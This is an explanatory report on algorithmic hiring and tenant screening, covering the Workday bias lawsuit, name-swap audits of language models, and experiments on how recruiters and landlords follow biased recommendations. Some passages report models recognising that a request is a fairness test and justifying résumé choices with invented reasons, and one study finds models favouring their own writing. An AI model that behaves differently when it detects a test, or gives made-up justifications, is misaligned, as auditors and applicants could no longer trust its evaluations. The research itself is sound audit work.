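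The June ruling allows people who live and apply for jobs in other states to use California law against a vendor based in California. Judge Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Following a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, she held that an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. The plaintiffs can therefore pursue Workday under state law without first proving a case against each of hundreds of employers. California has also written disparate impact into its own statutes, so the state claims are less exposed to the federal retreat from the theory.

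Judge Lin also allowed one of the new plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, to argue that hiring software can detect poor health indirectly, from medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. A scoring model might pick up such a pattern without anyone having asked for it, unlike an employment-gap filter, which an employer chooses knowingly.

Judge Lin dismissed FaithLinh Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans. She also struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. She rejected both because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

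In June, the judge refused to dismiss certain claims. The plaintiffs did not ask her to approve a class until September. Some coverage overstated the June ruling, including ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, which reported that a judge had given the go-ahead for a class action.

### Who holds the evidence

To make a case for disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. For a match score, they need to know what label each of a large number of applicants received, what happened to each application, and whether each applicant belonged to the group in question. No single person or company has all of this information readily available, and applicants have the least, often only a rejection email.

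| Evidence | Who holds it | Obstacle for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's tests of its tools for bias | Workday | Attorney-client privilege |
| Which employers switched on a feature | Workday | Applicants can't see the setting |
| The score each applicant received | Each employer, on Workday's servers | Employer's consent or a court order |
| Who got an interview or an offer | Each employer, on Workday's servers | Hundreds of separate employers |
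| Applicants' ages | Often nobody | Graduation years are a rough substitute |

Workday's own bias tests would be the simplest evidence. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who was handling disputes over evidence in the case, ruled that the company could keep them secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. According to Maatman and colleagues, Workday told the court that its lawyers had selected the data, that the testing was for legal advice, not business, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had publicised the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege.

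The ruling is reasonable in that a company that had to give its opponents every unfavourable test result might not test at all, and then nobody would find or fix the problem. But it also lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results, so people reading its fact sheet can't tell whether those results were good or bad. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, concluded that companies should have their lawyers direct such testing so that it stays privileged. If vendors follow that advice, even favourable results will become harder to get.

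Privilege covers Workday's analysis, but the plaintiffs could do their own if they had the underlying records. They asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, and Judge Beeler refused that request too. A party to a lawsuit must hand over documents it controls, which she took to mean documents it has a legal right to obtain on demand. Workday stores the data, but its contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential information except under a court order. The plaintiffs argued that this exception gave Workday control, although the exception would apply only once a court had issued the order they were seeking.

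A year earlier, Judge Lin had mentioned the same exception as a reason to think Workday could supply the data needed to notify applicants. The two rulings concern different purposes and don't strictly conflict, but together they left the plaintiffs in an awkward position. They had already sent subpoenas to other companies, some of which replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

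She did order Workday to produce its reports to the government on the make-up of its own workforce, and its records from the federal office that checks government contractors for discrimination. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents might show whether it knew of any disparities. They are a poor substitute for customers' data, because one company's workforce reflects who applied, who accepted and who stayed, as well as whom the software favoured.

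Employers often avoid asking applicants their age. This makes it harder to discriminate by age on purpose, but a scoring model could still put older people at a disadvantage, and there would be no record of ages with which to measure the effect. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that age could be estimated from graduation years or length of experience, as it had been from graduation dates in an earlier case against Google. Such estimates will be wrong for people who went to college late, and some older applicants deliberately leave the dates out.

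### The fight over group claims

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action. People can belong to a class action without signing up, whereas they must sign up to join a collective. The proposed classes are nationwide and concern race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the classes and the other asking the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both.

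In 2025, Judge Lin provisionally accepted the main argument for a group case. If the software marks down older applicants, it does so for all of them, so the claim can be tested for everyone with one set of statistics. The effects may vary between employers, as they do between regions of a national company. Lin cited a case about promotions at Costco in which a court approved a nationwide analysis even though some regions showed no discrimination. A group case is also more practical, because an individual applicant would need records from every employer that turned her down to prove a disparity that might appear only across thousands of applications.

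Workday replies that there is no single practice to examine. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to use them and how to configure them. The classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday says recruiters and hiring managers at those employers chose whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

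That last point has some force, because a label's effect depends on the recruiter. Recruiters at one employer may read every application, while those at another may skip any marked "low". If delegation is what makes Workday an agent, the second employer has delegated far more than the first. The plaintiffs can answer that Workday sells both employers the same labels for the same purpose, and that an unfair label puts an applicant at a disadvantage even if a recruiter reads the file. The outcome may depend on whether Judge Lin maintains her view that the injury is unequal competition.

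The features' separate origins are also a stronger argument against group claims now than in 2025, when Judge Lin deferred the issue to this stage. Evidence that Candidate Skills Match scores older people lower would prove nothing about Spotlight. This might justify dividing the case by feature rather than rejecting group claims altogether, since everyone scored by the same feature would still share the same question.

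Workday's most damaging claim about the evidence is that nothing shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. They know that they applied through Workday and did not get the job, but most could not know whether the employer had turned on an AI feature. Some of this gap exists because Workday has access to evidence that applicants lack. Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the label an applicant received. The plaintiffs must still show that they belong together in one collective, and the standard is stricter now than when Judge Lin allowed the notices to go out.

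Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert also did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is right, the age claim involves the most people but has the least statistical support. It would also mean that nobody has measured the age disparity in the plaintiffs' data, which is not evidence that the software treats older applicants fairly.

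Workday also compared employers that had enabled a challenged feature with those that had not. In their declarations, the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. On these numbers, about four-fifths of the employers weren't using the features, so the features can't explain those employers' rejections. This weakens the inference that started the case, which was that many rejections through Workday pointed to a fault in its AI.

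The comparison is much less useful for showing that the features are harmless. Suppose 4% of older applicants get an interview at employers where a feature is off and only 2% where it is on, while 4% of younger applicants get one either way. The impact ratio for older applicants with the feature on would be 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold. Yet 96 of every 100 older applicants would report rejection or silence with the feature off and 98 of every 100 with it on, so their declarations would look the same. People who join a lawsuit over rejections are also unlikely to have gotten interviews. A proper comparison would need selection rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, which would have to come from the customers' records.

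Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person who joined would have to pursue the federal age claim alone, and few are likely to find that worth the cost. If she approves the classes, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the software caused a disparity and that employers had delegated part of the decision to Workday. Housing cases also raise the question of how closely a vendor must be involved in a rejection to be liable for it, and the dispute over CrimSAFE depended on proximate cause.

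## Tests of software that ranks résumés

The plaintiffs suing Workday still lack the records that would show how its match scores affect different groups. Researchers without such records can instead test the underlying technology by giving a model résumés they have written or altered. These tests have found bias in both directions. Separate trials with real applicants suggest that software can pick better candidates than recruiters, although the software could not reject people on its own in any of them.

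### How a ranking model works

Some ranking models learn from an employer's past applications. Engineers turn each résumé into a list of features, such as degrees, former employers and individual words, and note whether the applicant got an offer. A statistical program then finds the weights that best predict those outcomes and uses them to score new résumés. Bias can enter through the outcomes. If recruiters seldom interviewed graduates of a certain college, few of those graduates got offers, and the program will give the college a low weight even if they would have done the job well.

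An embedding model can be used to rank résumés without hiring records. It converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the job posting and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close their lists are to the posting's, usually measured by cosine similarity. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For example, with lists of two numbers, a résumé at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a posting at (0.8, 0.6), and a résumé at (1, 0) scores 0.80.

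Such a model could match "kept twelve wards supplied" to "inventory control", although the phrases share no words. But the numbers reflect the whole text, including the applicant's name. The model learned its associations from ordinary writing, and if that writing links some names more closely to certain occupations, a name can move a résumé up or down the list.

An employer can also give a large language model the job posting and one or two résumés, and ask for a yes or no, a score, or the better candidate. The answer depends on both patterns in the text the model learned from and post-training, in which the developer adjusts how the model responds. Either can introduce a bias, and post-training meant to remove a bias may overcorrect. The wording of the request and the order of the résumés can also affect the answer.

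### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from ten years of past résumés, most of which came from men. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. A team had been building the tool since 2014. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each of which recognised about 50,000 terms from old résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

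By 2015 the company had realised that the tool treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they might still have sorted candidates unfairly in some other way. An engineer looking for bias would probably notice "women's" but might not suspect a verb like "captured", and thousands of other terms could each reveal a little about an applicant's sex.

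The tool also often recommended unqualified people, its results were almost random, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its recommendations. There is no public evidence that the tool decided the outcome for any applicant.

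### Identical résumés, different names

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's models the way Amazon's engineers could, but they can run a name-swap audit, in which they submit copies of a résumé that differ only in the name and compare the results. Wendy Pincus ran a similar test at iTutorGroup by changing her birth date.

The method for testing this software comes from experiments on human recruiters. In a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Software would therefore have to be quite biased to do worse than human recruiters.

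Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited three embedding models in an influential early study. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases and names associated with women in 11.1%. Each case was a statistical comparison between groups, so the result does not mean that a white applicant outranked an otherwise identical Black applicant 85% of the time.

### What audits of newer models found

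*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of made-up applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States, answering yes or no on whether to offer a phone screening. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two applications different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Across all pairs, this gave white names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points, similar to the gap among human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

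The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No difference between groups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The audit used only 12 basic résumés for hiring, so it may have missed biases that depend on the occupation.

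Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias from names. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using names associated with different races, ethnicities and Indian castes.

Other audits found clearer gaps. An and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 résumés. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An audit that reports results by race and by gender but not by the two combined could miss this, because higher scores for Black women might cancel out lower scores for Black men.

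Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The average estimate was higher for the male versions every time, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini in the ordinary recruiter's role, the gap was $899.

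A model can also treat groups equally and still choose badly, since software that picked applicants at random would pass a name-swap audit. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

When the candidates differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%. Most models' errors came from choosing neither candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. Accuracy fell by an average of nine points on real, anonymised résumés, which are messier. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but an employer that picks a small, cheap model could still get results like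 Llama's.

Castleman and colleagues also made the models choose between equally qualified people. Overall, the models chose white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models is part of the answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first pushed models away from the bias in their training text, sometimes too far, and later brought them closer to neutral. This fits their results, but they did not test the explanation directly, and their evidence for the starting point comes from a single 2023 model. They did show that a bias found in one model can't be assumed to exist in its successor.

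A model can favour different groups when choosing candidates and when estimating their pay, so an employer that checked only its shortlists would miss bias in the salary estimates. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but gave them lower salaries.

When a model compares résumés, their order can also affect the result. Roy and colleagues found that changing the order in a pair significantly altered which résumé the models selected. In Vohra and Ravikiran's four-person rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity, though the data were not enough to firmly establish that the order effect was larger.

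Researchers can randomise the order of the résumés so that no group benefits from it. A commercial product that always lists applicants by time of arrival might favour early ones. Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem, and Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did.

Results also depend on whether the model may decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues told the models they could abstain when two candidates were equally qualified, but most still picked one in more than 10% of cases. The models sometimes justified the choice with an invented reason, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had much the same layout.

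Keita and colleagues changed the descriptions on the résumés as well as the names. The male versions had words such as "decisive", while the female versions had words such as "empathetic". When they separated the two effects, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. An applicant can change how she describes herself more easily than her name, but she would first need to know that the description was lowering her salary estimate.

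The employer's text can have a similar influence. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) discusses a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT carried gendered language from job postings into its assessments of candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), whom Keita and colleagues cite, found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the request included realistic context. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. A model may therefore look fairer in a test with a short prompt than it would be in an employer's system.

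Finally, the models may recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of a profile under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also always ranked the four copies equally. These ties may not have been a response to being tested, because the models also tied copies that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, and a tie is the sensible answer for identical candidates. When the researchers instead mixed the names among profiles of varying quality, the models identified the test only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap.

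### Résumés written by language models

Applicants now use language models to write résumés that other language models score. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether this gives them an advantage. The researchers took 2,245 résumés people had written before generative AI became common, used several models to generate new versions, and then had the models compare the results.

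In one study, language models tended to favour their own versions of résumés over those written by people or other models, even after the researchers accounted for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half.

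These shortlists were simulated, and a real applicant seldom knows which model an employer uses. But if one model is popular with both employers and applicants, many applicants will happen to use the same model as the employer. Someone who writes her own résumé could then rank lower for a reason unrelated to her skills, and a name-swap audit would not detect this because both copies of the résumé would have the same style.

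Castleman and colleagues did not find that Claude and Gemini were consistently more accurate on résumés the models had written. This result doesn't rule out a bias toward their own writing, because each comparison was between résumés by the same writer, so neither candidate could gain from the style.

### Trials with real applicants

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) provides the best evidence for automated résumé screening. A large company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer for a software engineering job. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Cowgill randomly selected half of the 800 for an automatic interview, and the company's screeners assessed everyone else as usual. The company made offers on the advice of its interviewers,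 who did not know how anyone had been selected.

The screeners would have rejected about 30% of the candidates the model approved. These candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, but the company reviewed all new code for quality and did not reward people for writing more of it. Cowgill's draft leaves several comparisons with the screeners' own choices blank, so the size of the advantage over them is less certain than its direction.

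The gains came mainly from candidates with unconventional backgrounds, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral or previous experience. This is surprising because the model was trained on the decisions of the same kind of screeners who tended to reject these candidates. Cowgill's explanation is that human prejudice is inconsistent. On some days, or with some screeners, an unconventional candidate gets an interview and does well, and the model can learn from those cases.

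Suppose candidates of type A would pass an interview 60% of the time and those of type B only 20%, but recruiters prejudiced against A choose A over B in only 30 of 100 cases. The A candidates then get 30 interviews and 18 offers, while the B candidates get 70 interviews and 14 offers. A model trained to predict offers will rank A higher, even though the recruiters usually chose B. If the recruiters had chosen A only 20 times, A would have received 12 offers and B 16, and the model would have reproduced their prejudice by ranking B higher. So a model trained on biased decisions can reduce the bias or preserve it, depending on how consistently people discriminated.

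In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) sought to learn about overlooked candidates without relying on recruiters' inconsistency. They used past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. One model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Another added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%, but the plausible range is 8% to 12% for one and 3% to 17% for the other, this model selects the second for an interview because she might be much better. The result of her interview then improves later predictions about similar applicants.

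| Who selected the applicants | Share eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model using predicted chance only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models chose people who were far more likely to be hired. The ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen. The model with the bonus more than doubled that share, but its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. An employer that looked only at the hiring rate would choose the ordinary model and might never learn that the other would have selected a much larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants.

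This was a simulation. The company had randomly assigned applicants to screeners, but its recruiters had made all the actual choices. For people who never got an interview, Li and colleagues had to estimate the outcome from similar applicants who did. Being hired also required the approval of the company's interviewers, so any prejudice among them would affect the measure of success. Data on performance ratings and promotions supported the same conclusion, but covered only a small group of employees.

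More recent trials have mostly tested AI interviews, which give recruiters information that a résumé lacks. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and a résumé score, and for a randomly chosen group they also saw a report on the interview. They then chose finalists, and a hiring manager who did not know about the reports interviewed the finalists and decided who passed. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

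In their second experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a process with or without an AI interview. Finalists from the AI process passed at a rate 20 percentage points higher than those from the other process. The estimates from both experiments are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 1 to 34 points in the first and about −3 to 43 in the second. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, which makes the interviewing software.

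Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a much larger trial at a recruitment firm. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. In their 2026 version, they add that more people started work and stayed, with no drop in productivity. Because the software asked the questions but people judged the answers, the trial supports using AI to improve interviews but not to select applicants.

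Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human and machine judgment directly. They advertised three technology jobs on behalf of an organization and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different interview formats or to none. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same recorded answers. A shortlist based on the AI scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities. The AI scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Neither set of scores determined those careers, so this comparison is fairer than checking whether the employer's own interviewers agreed.

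About 75% of the applicants whom Aka and colleagues invited to the AI interview never completed it. In the trial by Avery and colleagues, recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for live online interviews, and the drop was larger among women. Some of the most qualified applicants were among those who left. A tool can therefore assess women more fairly but also lead more of them to drop out before they are assessed.

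None of these trials tested automatic rejection. Cowgill's model could only give people interviews, and anyone it scored poorly still went to a human screener. His results are a good reason to let software pick out candidates whom recruiters would overlook, but a weaker reason to let it reject people before anyone reads their résumés, because the trial did not show how many good candidates were among the roughly 39,000 it scored below the cutoff. Ali (2026) has registered a trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, that randomises AI-assisted assessment of CVs and will follow the performance of the people hired, which should add evidence on the quality of selection.

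### From made-up résumés to a real product

A name-swap audit is a good way to establish cause. If a model's answers shift across thousands of pairs of résumés when only the name changes, a difference in qualifications can't explain the shift. Anyone with access to the model can run the audit before an employer relies on the model and repeat it after each update.

A commercial product includes more than a model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a hiring system that removes personal information before it scores a résumé, so testing only the model with swapped names would reveal little about how that system treats people. Removing names can also change the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored the named ones lower and others scored them higher.

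The procedure used to get a decision from the model also affects who advances. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared a single request for a decision with a discussion between two AI agents, one representing the employer and one the candidate. On 191 borderline applications, GPT-5.5 advanced 4.5% with the single request and 26.2% with the discussion. The discussion also rejected some applicants whom the single request had advanced, so a lower threshold alone does not explain the difference.

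Name swaps also miss most of what the law calls disparate impact. Cowgill's model generally did not use names, and the problems Dastin described at Amazon involved colleges and words other than names. Changing "Emily" to "Greg" would not have changed those features. Real groups of applicants differ in their career breaks, education and ways of describing their work. A name-swap audit deliberately removes those differences, so it comes closer to testing for disparate treatment. Audits that also vary affiliations or awards can detect more, but the main audits above concentrated on race, ethnicity and gender. They did not vary age, which is the basis of the collective action against Workday.

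The gap measured in an audit is also hard to apply to an employer that advances a different share of applicants. Suppose a model advances 56% of white applicants and 54% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.96, above the four-fifths threshold. An employer with hundreds of applicants might advance only 5% of white applicants. If the gap remained two points, it would advance 3% of Black applicants, and the ratio would be 0.6. The gap might well shrink as the cutoff rises, but an audit at one pass rate can't show whether it does.

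Measuring a product's real effect requires records like those the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to obtain. Outsiders usually see at most the summary figures that laws such as New York City's require employers to publish.

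## Do recruiters and landlords correct the software?

The biases that audits find in ranking models would do less harm if the people using the software noticed and corrected them. When vendors answer complaints by saying that the employer or landlord decides, they assume that this happens. Several experiments have tested that assumption by giving people recommendations, some of them biased, and recording what they chose.

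### Shortlisting with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

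The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other three, participants saw simulated recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, based the moderate level on how strongly three real embedding models preferred white candidates, and also reversed it for some participants. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These were the results for well-paid jobs such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner:

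| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. They went against severe bias only about one time in ten, and about one time in seven for low-paid jobs. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

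Taking an implicit association test before the screening task raised the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by about 13%. The test measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status. But it seems to have affected which candidates people preferred for which jobs, with no significant sign that it made them follow the AI less. The result is therefore weak evidence that bias training would protect applicants from biased software.

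The experiment also made it easy to defer to the AI. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following its recommendations could not produce a worse shortlist. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the results can't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake. But many real applicants near a cutoff are hard to separate, and a biased recommendation can easily sway the choice between them. Participants also didn't read very carefully, since they picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%) without the AI's encouragement.

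### Professionals who often ignored the AI

Wilson and colleagues recruited their participants online, and most were not recruiters. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants had actually taken an arithmetic task, and the human resources staff earned more if a person they hired had done well on it.

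Some participants worked without AI. Others used either a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality or a "generic" one that included both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

These professionals followed the AI much less closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

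Yet the generic model, which was discriminatory, still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the participants tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. So people can override software often without removing its bias, because their overrides may be unrelated to it. The fair model also did not eliminate the participants' other preferences, such as for applicants of their own nationality.

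### How far down the list recruiters read

In both experiments, the person choosing saw every candidate, but in practice a recruiter sees only part of a long list. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them 100 recommended candidates for each job, which they can use or skip.

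On average, recruiters saw short summaries of 106 candidates per job, clicked on 24 for more detail and contacted 23. Jobindex had set the software's list at 100 candidates because recruiters already looked at about that many. Recruiters could find anyone the software ranked lower only through their own searches.

Kaya and Bogers calculated what amounts to an impact ratio for women, based on everyone in the database. In the jobs where recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.71 if they had contacted the same number of people straight from the top of the software's list. The ratio for the people they actually contacted was 0.85. Much of the improvement came from candidates the recruiters found afterwards by searching, who had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the recommended candidates they contacted.

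This is the best evidence for the vendors' reply, since it comes from real work and shows people partly correcting a skewed list. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations had a ratio of 0.81, so those who used them also did slightly better than people alone. That comparison is less reliable because recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the industry or difficulty of the job. The ratios also don't account for qualifications, so a month with many vacancies in a mostly male trade could lower them without any bias.

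Whether a ranking looks fair can also depend on how far the recruiter reads. Suppose a list contains 50 men and 50 women, with three women in the first ten places and 23 in the first 50. The impact ratio for women is 0.43 if the recruiter stops after ten, 0.85 after 50, and 1 if the recruiter reads everyone. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) found that rankings in 412 lists from a résumé search engine were more likely to count as fair when users looked at more results.

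A candidate's position in the list matters even if the order has nothing to do with race or gender. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a recruiter who scores candidates fairly but whose errors depend on when she reads a file. Even among the candidates she reads before stopping, two equally good people may get different scores because of their places in the list. A quota for women would not solve this, because the shortlist could meet it and still leave out a woman as good as one it included. Neither of these studies measured how much moving up a list improves a candidate's chance of being contacted. Measuring that would require randomly reordering the lists that working recruiters see.

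### How landlords read screening reports

A landlord usually has far fewer applicants than a recruiter and could in principle read every screening report. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) tested how landlords use the information in these reports. It recruited 209 people who said they were renting out property, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each judged 25 simulated reports, for 5,225 decisions in all. They could accept the applicant, refuse, or accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent.

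All the applicants had fair credit, and no names appeared. Some had no record. Others had a minor or unresolved one, such as a misdemeanour, an arrest or an eviction case that a judge had dismissed. The rest had a serious record, such as a felony conviction or an eviction order. So randomly assigned three report formats. One said only that a record existed. Another gave a risk score of low, mid or high, with the details behind a link. The third gave the details without a score. His regression results imply these acceptance rates, including acceptances with a deposit:

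| Report format | No record | Minor or unresolved record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record flagged, no details | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Risk score, details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |
| Details, no score | 95% | 72% | 60% |

Details in the report did not help applicants with minor or unresolved records, and they hurt applicants with serious criminal records. Landlords accepted 72% of applicants with minor or unresolved records when the report explained the record and 74% when it did not. When landlords saw the details of an eviction record but no score, they made no significant distinction between a case that had only been filed and one that had ended in an eviction order. Yet research from Washington, DC, cited by So, found that only 5.5% of the evictions landlords filed in 2018 were carried out.

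Risk scores had a stronger effect, which So interprets as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other valid information is available. This explanation is convincing for the middle group, where a "mid" score made landlords more likely to refuse people whose cases might have been dismissed. It is less clear for serious records, because the "high" score correctly summarised those applicants' worse histories. Landlords also had to click to see the details in this format, so the experiment can't fully separate the influence of the score from the effort of opening the details.

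About half of the landlords who described their approach in written comments said they had a blanket policy on eviction records. "Who wants to deal with that headache?" one asked. But 60% said they weighed the details of criminal records. The decisions were hypothetical, and 87% of the participants managed ten units or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about large companies.

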